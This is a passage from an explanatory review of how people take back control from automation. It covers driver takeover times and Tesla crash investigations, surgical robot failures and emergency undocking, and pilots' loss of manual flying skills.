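Response times are harder to measure when the automation fails silently, without asking the driver to take over. Within the same experiment, drivers responded 0.58 seconds later without a request than with one. But averaging across all the studies makes drivers without a request look faster, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75, probably because experiments without a request mostly involved Level 2 automation, where drivers were already supposed to be watching the road.

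These experiments also need a visible event to start timing from, such as a car braking ahead, so they measure how quickly people respond to that event. If a car stops detecting traffic in fog but continues smoothly, the driver may see nothing wrong until very late, and takeover times measured in a laboratory don't apply.

### Why more time makes people slower

A longer time budget lengthens the takeover time. An earlier review of 25 studies found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a budget of three seconds, 2.05 with four, 2.69 with six and 3.04 with seven. Most of the extra time is probably useful, rather than a sign that longer budgets make drivers sluggish.

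Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by distinguishing how fast people can respond from how fast they have reason to, as research on ordinary braking does. A driver with two seconds grabs the wheel, while one with ten can look at the road, check a mirror and move the seat forward before switching off the automation. The takeover time therefore includes actions that a designer would want the driver to take.

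Shorter time budgets also lower the average takeover time for a statistical reason. If the car reaches an obstacle after five seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of six. The average excludes people who never reacted before the collision, so short budgets remove the slowest drivers from the data. The effect is too large for this to explain all of it, but it does make short budgets look better than they are.

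The relationship also has exceptions. Liang and colleagues' review lists a 2024 experiment in which the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with eleven, then fell to 3.08 seconds with fifteen. In two other experiments, adding three seconds to a budget of about four seconds made almost no difference. Drivers may have no reason to wait longer once they have had time to look around and get comfortable.

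Designers therefore can't treat takeover time as fixed. If drivers given seven seconds take over after three on average, a manufacturer might conclude that five seconds would be plenty. Drivers given five seconds might well take over sooner, which would seem to confirm the decision, but they would do so by skipping the mirror check. In several experiments with short time budgets, drivers responded quickly but braked or steered sharply.

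Liang, Calvert and van Lint propose that cars calculate the time budget for each handover by predicting the driver's takeover time and adding a buffer for what comes afterwards. Across ten earlier studies, they found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and recommended budgets that were 6.00 seconds longer on average. By that estimate, drivers would need more than twice as long after their first input as before it. However, the recommended budgets ranged from about 7 to 15 seconds, and the studies did not share a standard for deciding what was long enough.

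The buffer could also be too long. Drivers who receive a request well before any visible problem may treat it as a false alarm. The review suggests that outcomes improve with more time and then slowly decline, but this is still a hypothesis. Nobody has established where outcomes peak, and the best length seems to depend on the drivers and the criterion used. Older participants in one study preferred 45 seconds to 15, while another study concluded that 10 seconds was a good compromise between safety and efficiency.

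### Why the average misleads

Even if drivers take over in three seconds on average, a five-second budget may be too short for some of them. Takeover times can't fall below zero but have no firm upper limit, so a few very slow drivers give the distribution a long tail on one side.

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution, has this shape. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Their logarithms then have a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) = 0.223, which gives a standard deviation of 0.472, and a mean of ln 3 − 0.223/2 = 0.987.

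The share of drivers who need more than seven seconds can be calculated from the natural logarithm of 7, which is 1.946. Subtracting the mean, 0.987, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.472, gives 2.03, so seven seconds lies about two standard deviations above the mean on the logarithmic scale. About 2 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The same calculation gives the other rows, and the last column shows how far a car travels in each row's time at 120 km/h.

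| Time after the request | Drivers who have not yet taken over | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 41% | 100 m |
| 5 seconds | 9% | 167 m |
| 7 seconds | 2% | 233 m |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% | 333 m |

A five-second budget would therefore be too short for about one driver in eleven, even before allowing any time for the manoeuvre. With ten seconds, 0.3 percent of takeovers would still be late, or about 2,700 in every million. To give ten seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle at this speed, the car also has to recognise it from a third of a kilometre away.

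An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation also puts 9 percent of drivers beyond five seconds, so the two curves are hard to tell apart at that point. But the bell curve puts fewer than two drivers in a million beyond ten seconds. A manufacturer who wrongly chose it would underestimate the number of takeovers that late by a factor of more than a thousand.

Experiments are too small to settle the question directly, since many have about 20 participants. If 0.3 percent of drivers need more than ten seconds, a study that times 20 people once each has about a 95 percent chance of including none of them.

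Anything that raises the average takeover time also tends to widen the spread. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the means and standard deviations in their studies. Suppose that holding a device adds 1.33 seconds to the average in the example, and that the spread grows in proportion. Although the average grows by less than half, the share of drivers needing more than seven seconds rises from 2 to about 10 percent, and the share needing more than ten rises from 0.3 to about 2 percent. On these assumptions, 90 percent of drivers have taken over after about seven seconds, close to what Kuehn and colleagues measured for their Tetris players.

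### When there is no hurry

Most handovers in everyday use should be routine, for example before a motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton of the University of Southampton observed that researchers had concentrated on emergencies and neglected these more frequent cases. Their experiment put 26 drivers aged 20 to 52 in a simulated car travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The requests to take over came in normal motorway traffic, with no hazard ahead.

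The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control. Jarosch and colleagues report medians of 4.6 seconds for people with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for people reading a magazine. At that speed, the quickest driver travelled about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800.

The slowest driver took 25.7 seconds but had no reason to rush, and might have been faster in an emergency. For a planned handover, however, designers need to know how long people take when they aren't rushed. A system that allowed only seven or eight seconds before a motorway exit, because that was enough in emergency experiments, would put ordinary drivers under pressure for no benefit. In The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.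 Designers would also need a fallback, such as an automatic stop, because any time limit would be too short for somebody.

### From first input to real control

Researchers stop timing a takeover when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees, but the late mirror checks in the German simulator suggest that the driver may still not know what is in the next lane. Other experiments also find that drivers can take over quickly but drive poorly. Jarosch and colleagues describe one in which drivers who had been watching a video or reading news on the car's central display took over as quickly as drivers with nothing to do, but steered worse. If the researchers had recorded only the takeover time, they would have missed this difference.

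In the Delft experiment, Liang, Kästle and colleagues tried to predict the speed and quality of takeovers separately. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their more reflexive actions. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can do and what the situation demands. A driver could therefore notice the crash ahead immediately but still change lanes poorly because the traffic was too much for them. The researchers measured both factors partly through questionnaires that drivers completed after each takeover, so a driver who felt that it had gone badly may have given lower scores for everything.

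Merat, Jamson and colleagues at the University of Leeds followed drivers for longer in *Transition to manual* (2014). Their simulated car returned control either at regular intervals or after the driver had been looking away from the road. In both cases, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. A car at 120 km/h travels more than 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. Drivers' gaze was steadier when they could predict the handover, and stayed unsettled for some time when they had been looking away.

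This result and the earlier finding that drivers steadied a vehicle within a few seconds can both be true, because a car can stay safely in its lane while the driver makes more corrections than usual. For most purposes, a driver who is still a little unsteady after 20 seconds has taken over successfully. But they are less able to deal with a second problem, such as a car cutting in just after the roadworks that caused the handover.

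Researchers haven't agreed on how to score a takeover. Liang and colleagues' review lists 38 indicators, some of which can conflict. Hard braking, for example, keeps the car further from the obstacle ahead and so improves the minimum time to collision, but it also alarms the driver and may leave the car behind too little time to stop.

### What crash records show

*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles on motorway-type roads. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, which is the best-known figure about late handovers on the road.

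No driver could have done much in that second, since the average driver in a simulator would not yet have touched the controls. But these drivers were supposed to be watching the road, not waiting for a request. In crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

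In all 11 crashes, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel before the impact. Nine of the cars gave no warning about the driver's engagement until the last minute before the crash, and four gave none at all during that period of automated driving. These drivers were ready by the car's measure, but they had not reacted to a hazard that had been in view for several seconds.

The regulator later extended its analysis to 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Many turned out to be another driver's fault or unrelated to Autopilot. But in 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck something in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the crash.

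| How long the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In the lognormal example, 91 percent of drivers take over within five seconds of a request. More than half of the drivers in the crash data had at least five seconds to see the hazard. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all.

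The regulator looked only at crashes, so its records leave out drivers who noticed the hazard and braked in time, and nobody knows how many did. Tesla itself learns automatically of only some crashes, mainly those severe enough to set off airbags or seat-belt tensioners. The crash records therefore can't give a failure rate or establish that laboratory times are simply too optimistic. They do show a kind of failure that takeover experiments rarely capture, in which a driver who is meant to be supervising never starts to take over.

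#### Handovers that nobody noticed

In another 55 crashes in the regulator's detailed analysis, drivers seem to have taken over steering by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off Autopilot's steering, but its cruise control kept the car moving. The drivers apparently did not realise that the car was no longer steering, much as the L-1011 crew did not realise that their autopilot had disengaged. Takeover time measured to the driver's first input would be zero in all 55 cases, yet in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after Autopilot stopped steering.

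Silent failures have continued with newer systems. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires the driver to supervise. They occurred in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

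In a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers may not have known they needed to intervene. It asked for the time between an alert and the system disengaging, and between the last visibility alert and each crash. These figures would show how much time drivers get to take over on real roads, which simulator studies cannot show.

How companies count crashes also affects what these records show about takeovers. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla attributes a crash to Full Self-Driving only if the system was active at impact or within the previous five seconds. The regulator's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a hurry, loses control and hits a barrier eight seconds later, the crash counts under the regulator's rule but not under Tesla's. Given how long steering can take to settle, five seconds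 is too short to capture takeovers that fail after the driver's first input.

### How far the experiments apply

Professional test drivers seem to respond faster than the volunteers in simulators. Liang and colleagues' review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers and calculates a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the 2019 meta-analysis. Test drivers are usually trained and watching the road, so the figure probably shows what an attentive professional can do and would be a poor basis for deciding how much time to give a commuter who is reading.

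The volunteers have the advantage of knowing that the experiment is about automated driving, and they often receive a request within a minute of setting off, which also helps them. But they are in no danger, which may give them less reason to hurry. Nobody can say in general which of these influences is stronger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that simulators may correctly show what makes drivers respond faster or slower, even where the exact times do not apply on the road.

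The short sessions are a more serious limitation. Half an hour of monotonous travel may leave a driver drowsy, but the meta-analysis could not include sleepiness or the length of automated driving because few of the studies reported them. It is also unclear from the experiments how quickly people take over after using a system for months. They might be faster because they know its limits, or slower because they have never had to take over. Drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, but both took place on the same day, so this result does not show the effect of months of use.

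For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe time budget. They pointed out that accidents may come from extremely late responses, such as those beyond the 99.999th percentile, when a driver has fallen asleep at the wheel. Only one takeover in 100,000 is that slow, and their 129 studies had fewer than 5,000 participants in total.

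## What happens when a surgical robot stops mid-operation?

Usually the team pauses the operation to restart the robot or replace a part, and then the surgeon carries on. If the robot can't continue, the surgeon finishes with other instruments. The patient can often wait several minutes, whereas the drivers in Delft had seven seconds. But the team has much less time if the patient is bleeding or their heart has stopped. Any instrument that is gripping tissue also has to come out carefully, and the surgeon may be at a console away from the patient, with the robot's arms between them.

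What the surgeon has to take over depends on the robot. With machines such as the da Vinci, the surgeon makes every decision and controls every movement throughout the operation, so a fault only takes away a tool. Other robots carry out a step by themselves, such as cutting the bone for an artificial knee. If one of these stops, the surgeon has to take over a step that may be half finished, which is much closer to a driver taking over from an automated car.

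### Bone-cutting robots

ROBODOC, which surgeons first used in 1992, mills bone to fit an implant. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team's hospital in Singapore used it for knee replacements. The surgeon plans the cuts on a CT scan, opens the knee, and pins the thigh bone and shin bone rigidly to the robot. The surgeon then marks points on both bones so that the robot can match the plan to the patient. The robot makes all the cuts, but the surgeon can override it with a safety button.

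The most common fault is a workspace error, in which the robot calculates that the knee is outside its cutter's range. A member of the manufacturer's staff attends each operation to help with such errors. The team has little room to adapt, because the robot can only make the cuts in its plan. If nobody can fix the problem, the surgeon abandons the robot and finishes the operation by hand.

Reports differ widely on how often this happens. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* (Netravali, Shen and colleagues, 2013) gives figures for early patients in two German cities. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* (Nogalo, Meena and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 studies, including a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues specifically about aborted operations. *Early experiences with robot-assisted total knee arthroplasty* (2014) presents the Singapore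 team's first results.

| Operations | Robot | Robot abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 knee replacements in Frankfurt | ROBODOC | 5 |
| 70 knee replacements in Kassel | CASPAR, a similar robot | 1 |
| 100 operations studied by Chun and colleagues | ROBODOC | 22 |
| 27 knee replacements in Singapore, 2012 | ROBODOC | 2 patients excluded for technical problems |
| 31 knee replacements in a later Singapore trial | ROBODOC | 3 |

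Surgeons gave up on the robot in 22 operations, but in 12 of those it had not started milling. They gave up twice during planning, five times after the patient was under anaesthetic but before the first incision, and five times after exposing the bone. In the other ten operations, milling had begun, so about one in ten of all operations involved a handover in the middle of the task. Nogalo and colleagues also describe this group as 62 knees, which would make the rates higher, but their percentages are based on 100 operations, and Liow and colleagues quote the same 22 percent.

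A surgical robot can also fail without stopping. The review lists no aborted operations for Park and Lee's 2007 trial of 32 robotic knee replacements, but it does list a ruptured tendon, a dislocated kneecap, two fractures and a nerve injury. Some of these injuries may have had other causes. But ROBODOC can't tell bone from soft tissue, so it can mill towards a tendon without warning. The surgeon has to keep tendons and ligaments away from the cutter or stop it in time.

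#### What happened to the patients

The surgeons in Frankfurt and Kassel completed the operations successfully by hand, according to Netravali and colleagues, some of whom worked for ROBODOC's manufacturer. The Kassel handover happened mid-task, because a faulty registration marker stopped the robot before it had finished milling the thigh bone.

The results from Singapore are less reassuring. Surgeons abandoned the robot in three procedures in the later trial, once because of a motor error and twice because of workspace errors at the shin bone. Liow and colleagues report aborting 10 percent of their robotic knee replacements, and say 3.2 percent of patients needed early repeat surgery because of technical errors after the team abandoned the robot. If these percentages refer to the trial's 31 patients, as they appear to, one of the three handovers led to a second operation. The surgeon had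 placed the shin-bone part of the implant too far toward the outer side of the knee and had to correct it 20 months later.

Three patients are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the one case illustrates how a surgical takeover can go wrong even when nobody is rushed. Surgeons normally attach guides to the bone to align a knee implant, and cut with a hand-held saw. A surgeon who takes over from ROBODOC has to return to this method partway through an operation planned for the robot, possibly on bone the robot has already partly cut. A mistake may be a few millimetres and go unnoticed for months, so measuring how quickly the surgeon makes the first cut would reveal almost nothing about how well the takeover went.

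The earlier Singapore study also shows how research can leave out evidence about handovers. The researchers wanted to establish that ROBODOC was safe and accurate, and they excluded the two patients whose operations ran into technical problems, the cases most relevant to understanding what happens in a handover.

#### Robots that guide the surgeon's hand

Many newer orthopaedic robots leave the cutter in the surgeon's hand and only restrict where it can go. In the 21 studies that Nogalo and colleagues reviewed, surgeons aborted total knee replacements only with robots that did the cutting themselves. Hand-guided robots can still fail. In one early series of partial knee replacements, a surgeon had to switch to manual technique because the robot could not match the shin bone to its plan.

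*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* covers 521 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2017 and 2021. Surgeons converted to manual technique in 71 of them, and 146 mentioned a delay, which lasted 17.9 minutes on average and up to an hour. In spinal surgery, surgeons at a British hospital abandoned or converted two of 39 procedures, according to *Robotic-Assisted Spinal Instrumentation from C1 to S1*.

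These delays keep the patient under anaesthetic with an open wound for longer, but they also give the surgeon time to look at the bone, consult the scan and decide what to do.

### When a steered robot fails

During a da Vinci operation, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot copies these movements with instruments inside the patient. An assistant stands at the bedside. According to *Intraoperative robotic surgical system-related problems in robot-assisted thoracoscopic surgery* (Ogihara, Omata and colleagues, 2024), a yellow light on the part of the robot beside the patient means that the team can deal with a fault without switching the system off, and a red light means that it must shut down. Messages also appear at the console and on a separate touchscreen, so both the surgeon and the people next to the patient are warned.

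At one hospital in Tokyo, 15 of 544 chest operations between 2012 and 2022 involved trouble with the robot. Twice the system stopped suddenly, once because it detected an abnormal electric current and once because its power cable had come out. In two other cases the instruments moved jerkily for no reason anyone could find. Restarting the robot solved all four problems.

The other 11 faults involved instruments. A robotic stapler, which seals and cuts tissue, failed three times on an airway and twice on the pulmonary artery. In one of the artery cases, the blade stopped partway. The doctor at the bedside completed the cuts with a hand-operated stapler, and neither artery bled. None of the 15 patients needed an emergency switch to open surgery or died within 90 days.

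Surgeons call a switch from the robot to open surgery or laparoscopy (keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments) a conversion. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) averaged earlier reports from individual hospitals and found that robots malfunctioned in about 3 percent of procedures. Malfunctions led to conversion in about 0.9 percent of procedures, ranging from 0.1 to 2.7 percent across hospitals.

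Later hospital studies found broadly similar results. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* covers 295 operations with a robot called Senhance, of which 3.4 percent involved a malfunction and 1 percent were converted, mostly because of difficult anatomy. Rates can look much worse in a small group. *Comparison of short-term surgical outcomes using da Vinci S, Si and Xi* reports that surgeons converted 2 of 30 stomach operations with an older da Vinci model because of machine trouble.

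The stomach operations also suggest that a robot failure is often less dangerous than an injury during surgery. The two patients whose robot failed lost 30 and 85 millilitres of blood. A third patient, whose surgeon used a newer model, needed open surgery because of an injury to a major vein and lost about 2.5 litres.

#### Fourteen years of US reports

Alemzadeh and colleagues also analysed 10,624 reports about surgical robots that the FDA received between 2000 and 2013, when US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic procedures. The data are old, but *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a review from July 2026, still calls them the most comprehensive available. In 1,104 of the reported events, the team interrupted the procedure to restart the robot, switch to a non-robotic technique or reschedule.

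Most of the conversions followed obvious faults, such as a system error or a lost picture. The faults that injured the most people rarely ended the robotic operation.

| Problem | Reports | Conversions | Reports classed as injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| System errors | 536 | 330 | 23 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 145 | 18 |
| Instruments moving or behaving unexpectedly | 1,078 | 93 | 52 |
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 38 | 119 |
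| Sparks from instruments, or damage to their protective covers | 1,111 | 18 | 193 |

A system error appears when the robot detects a problem it can't fix, and the team then has to restart the robot or stop using it. This is the kind of obvious failure Bainbridge asked for. A spark from a damaged instrument, by contrast, may burn tissue while the robot keeps working normally. The comparison is suggestive at best, because manufacturers and distributors supplied 98 percent of the reports, the categories overlap, and faults that hurt somebody may be more likely to reach the database.

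The database also misses many faults. It records malfunctions in 0.46 percent of procedures, about a sixth of the average rate at hospitals that counted their own. About one malfunction in nine was found before the operation started, when the team could still reschedule or choose another technique.

One report shows how a team can make a failure worse by trying to keep using the robot. During a chest operation, an electronic part failed, and a restart could not clear the resulting error. Instead of converting to surgery without the robot, the surgeon moved its camera by hand. The procedure became very long, the gas holding the surgical space open escaped, and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues also blame poor training and troubleshooting procedures. The surgeon knew that the robot had failed but had to decide when to give up on it, which a car driver at 120 km/h does not have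 to do.

### Getting the robot out of the way

In an emergency, the team may have to remove the robot before anyone can reach the patient. Surgeons call this undocking. The robot's arms hold both the instruments and the narrow tubes through which they enter the body. On some robots, the cart that carries the arms will not drive away while any arm is still attached, according to *Standardising robotic system setup*. The team needs a small hand tool to open an instrument that has locked shut, and a manual lever to move the cart if the power fails.

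There was no widely adopted standard procedure for this when Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026), in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, surveyed 52 surgeons, assistants and other specialists from ten countries. Two-thirds had experienced at least one emergency undocking. Over several rounds of voting, the panel agreed on 37 statements, which the researchers arranged into a procedure. When there is time for an orderly removal, the main steps are:

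1. The surgeon announces the emergency and says which arm, if any, is holding back bleeding. The team repeats this aloud.
2. The surgeon stops operating. The team straightens the other instruments, releases them from tissue and takes them out before detaching their arms.
3. The arm that is controlling the bleeding stays in place until somebody has controlled it another way, either with a hand-held instrument or through an open incision.
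4. The team removes that arm and moves the cart away. Meanwhile, the surgeon scrubs and comes to the bedside.

All 40 voters agreed with the third step. An earlier version required the team to insert a new tube for a hand-held instrument first, but only two-thirds accepted that. Panel members pointed out that the existing tubes would do, and that in practice the arm often stays in place until the surgeon has opened the patient up. Either way, the robot keeps one vital job while people take over the others. An automatic system that let go of everything as soon as the surgeon declared an emergency could restart the bleeding.

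If nobody can stop the bleeding, or the heart or breathing is failing, the surgeon has the instruments removed immediately. A trained assistant at the bedside may open the abdomen and pack the wound before the surgeon arrives, and the surgeon may use a quick antiseptic instead of scrubbing fully. The person who takes over may therefore be the assistant rather than the surgeon who was controlling the robot. The assistant is closer but may be much less experienced at open surgery.

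These steps are expert opinion, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole. The panel voted on each statement separately but not on their order, which can matter a great deal when a patient is bleeding. The panel included only two anaesthetists and none of the theatre staff who would move the cart.

#### How long it takes

Reliable times come mainly from simulations. *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* (Hübler, Hensel and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 simulated cardiac arrests in the operating theatres of a Dresden hospital, using a mannequin under surgical drapes. After four or five uneventful minutes, the monitor showed that the heart had stopped pumping effectively. Six teams each did the simulation three times. They received a debriefing and a flowchart after the first attempt, and the third came without notice three to five months later.

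The researchers compare their results with earlier cardiac arrest simulations by Patki and by Huser. In *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery*, Ballas, Cesta and colleagues (2019) simulated a bleeding blood vessel instead. They measured how long 21 gynaecologists took to begin opening the abdomen after recognising the need to undock the robot.

| Simulated emergency | What the researchers timed | Before training | After training |
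|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest (Hübler and colleagues) | Start of emergency to chest compressions | 58 s | 32 s |
| Cardiac arrest (Patki) | Time to resuscitation | 101 s | 48 s |
| Cardiac arrest (Huser) | Time to resuscitation | 71 s | 25 s |
| Bleeding (Ballas and colleagues) | Recognition to opening the abdomen | 139 s | 89 s |

Removing the robot accounts for only part of these times. In Dresden, removal took 21 seconds with a da Vinci and 41 seconds with the newer Hugo, but chest compressions began about equally soon with both. In five of the nine Hugo simulations, the team started compressions after removing all the instruments but while one or two arms were still attached. Hübler and colleagues nevertheless recommend removing the robot completely first, even though this delays compressions by some seconds. People can easily see whether the arms are clear, but they may miss an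 instrument still inside the body and could then press on the chest with a sharp tool inside the patient.

Much of the time teams saved came before they touched the robot. They began undocking 18 seconds after the arrest in the first round and 7 seconds after it in the third. In the first round, a third of the teams switched on the theatre lights or properly announced the emergency. By the third round, all of them switched on the lights and five of the six announced it. In six of the nine Hugo simulations, the robot's warning sounds went off as people removed the arms, adding noise when the team needed to talk.

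Training probably explains only part of the improvement. The teams had seen the same emergency before, and the gynaecologists knew the course was about undocking quickly. A mannequin is also easier to disconnect than a patient. In routine operations, the same Dresden staff needed 4 minutes to undock a da Vinci and 5.6 minutes to undock Hugo, although they had no reason to hurry.

*Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* describes 20 simulated conversions to open surgery in which teams made a different kind of error. The teams cut their conversion time by 55 percent with practice, and slower conversions tended to contain more errors. Confusion about the order of tasks contributed to 70 percent of the errors, while half involved people getting in each other's way and loss of sterility. Unlike a driver taking back control of a car, a surgical team has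 to coordinate its takeover, which can fail because two capable people reach for the same arm.

### Experiments with more autonomous robots

Researchers are developing robots that can stitch, hold tissue or clear away blood by themselves. The best-known is STAR, which has autonomously joined sections of intestine. A stitching robot could hand back control while its needle is halfway through the tissue, which is much more delicate than stopping while milling bone.

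Researchers have paid little attention to how a surgical robot returns control to the surgeon mid-operation. In *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures*, Hagmann, Hellings-Kuß and colleagues note that work on STAR and similar systems did not focus on this step. They describe another system that has a button for handing control to the robot but no equivalent switch for returning it to the surgeon.

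Part of the difficulty is mechanical. While the robot works by itself, its instrument may move to a position that no longer matches the surgeon's hand controls. If control passed straight back, the instrument could jump to match them. Some researchers have solved this by compensating for the difference when control switches, a surgical version of bumpless transfer.

Hagmann and colleagues tried a different method at the German Aerospace Center. Their robot follows a planned path, and the surgeon can push on the hand control to speed it up or slow it down without ending the automatic step. In a simulation, the instrument met a virtual wall and stopped against it instead of pushing through. The robot also completed training tasks that involved moving small objects and stitching. These tests show that the method works technically, but not how well a surgeon would cope with an unexpected handover.

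Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, came closer to that question by reviewing 32 studies of autonomous assistants that measured some effect on the surgeon or the task. They excluded 41 other papers for reporting nothing about human factors. About 70 percent of the included studies involved robots that moved the camera, and a surgeon who dislikes the view can usually stop and adjust it. The rest involved robots that handled tools, for example to pull tissue tight or suction blood. Most tests used artificial models of the body, and the others used computer simulations or tissue outside the body.

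Many of these robots helped surgeons. One reduced suturing time by 20 percent, and several lowered the surgeon's workload. Another adjusted its speed according to its confidence level in recognising the surgeon's actions. Slowing down could warn a surgeon of trouble before the robot stops, but only if the surgeon notices it and knows what it means.

For the 19 studies in which the surgeon also used a steered robot, the review lists results such as completion time, workload, collisions and success rates. None of the listed results describes how well a surgeon took over after the robot failed. A success rate can't show this, because when a robot completes every test on a silicone model, no one has a reason to take over.

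In *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery* (2021), Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues reported finding no study of how a robot's level of autonomy affected patients' outcomes. A useful experiment would stop the robot without notice at different points in a stitch, including while the needle is in the tissue, and measure the force on the tissue and the strength of the finished join as well as the time taken.

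## Do people lose the skills they need to take over?

Pilots lose these skills to some extent. Those who rarely fly by hand become less precise, and many struggle to navigate or deal with a fault without the automation. Studies of doctors who work with AI have had mixed results, and takeover experiments with drivers are too short to show whether skill fades over months or years.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

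In 2014, Casner and colleagues at NASA tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average. In the hardest flying task, the pilots flew using only the basic instruments, with no autopilot or flight director. Only two said they ever practised this at work. Even so, on the approach to landing they kept within 300 feet of every assigned altitude and missed only 3 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. Three times, a pilot drifted well off the approach path, but noticed quickly and broke off the landing. The pilots made more errors earlier in the descent, though not significantly more than with the autopilot on.

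The researchers then took away the computer that follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All but one could tune the beacon, and all but one could fly to it without difficulty. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Seven missed, by two nautical miles or more, the point where they should have abandoned the approach. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

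For the last test, the researchers disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but were less good at dealing with it.

| Failure | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
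| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

The airspeed failure resembled the one on Air France 447. At the first stall warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose, which the Air France copilot did not do, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, while the others had between four and 13. A real crew might do better, because the second pilot in the simulator was told not to help.

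Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. Disuse may plausibly explain the navigation errors, since all 16 pilots had learned to navigate by beacon and none still practised it. The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). They may have lost these skills by not following what the automation was doing, but they may also have been weaker pilots to begin with.

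### Precision depends on recent practice

Other researchers have found clearer signs that hand-flying skills fade. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared two groups of pilots whose recent practice differed as much as possible. Near the end of a simulated night flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and each pilot had to land by hand.

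| | 27 long-haul captains | 30 short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 50 | 30 |
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed outside licensing limits | 7 (26%) | 2 (7%) |

The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but they typically deviated more than twice as far from the approach path. The airline chose nearly all the pilots at random, which matters because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer for a test like this.

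But the two groups differed in more than recent practice. The captains were 20 years older and flew a much heavier aircraft. The first officers had also practised manual flying in their latest simulator sessions, while the captains had worked more on decision-making.

In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets, which let them separate the effect of rank from that of the type of flying. Fleet was the strongest predictor of precision, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. The fleets may still have differed in other ways, but a 2009 study by Ebbatson, as summarised by Haslbeck and colleagues, also found that flying in the previous few weeks mattered more than total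 career hours.

These results are compatible with NASA's. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, while the German researchers measured much smaller deviations. A pilot can therefore be rusty enough to fail a licensing check and still pass the NASA test. NASA also had no group of well-practised pilots for comparison, and the German studies did not test navigation or fault-finding. Together, the studies suggest that hand-flying becomes rougher without practice but usually remains good enough, while navigation and fault-finding decline more. That is bad for takeovers, because the pilot has to work out what is wrong before steering skill can help much.

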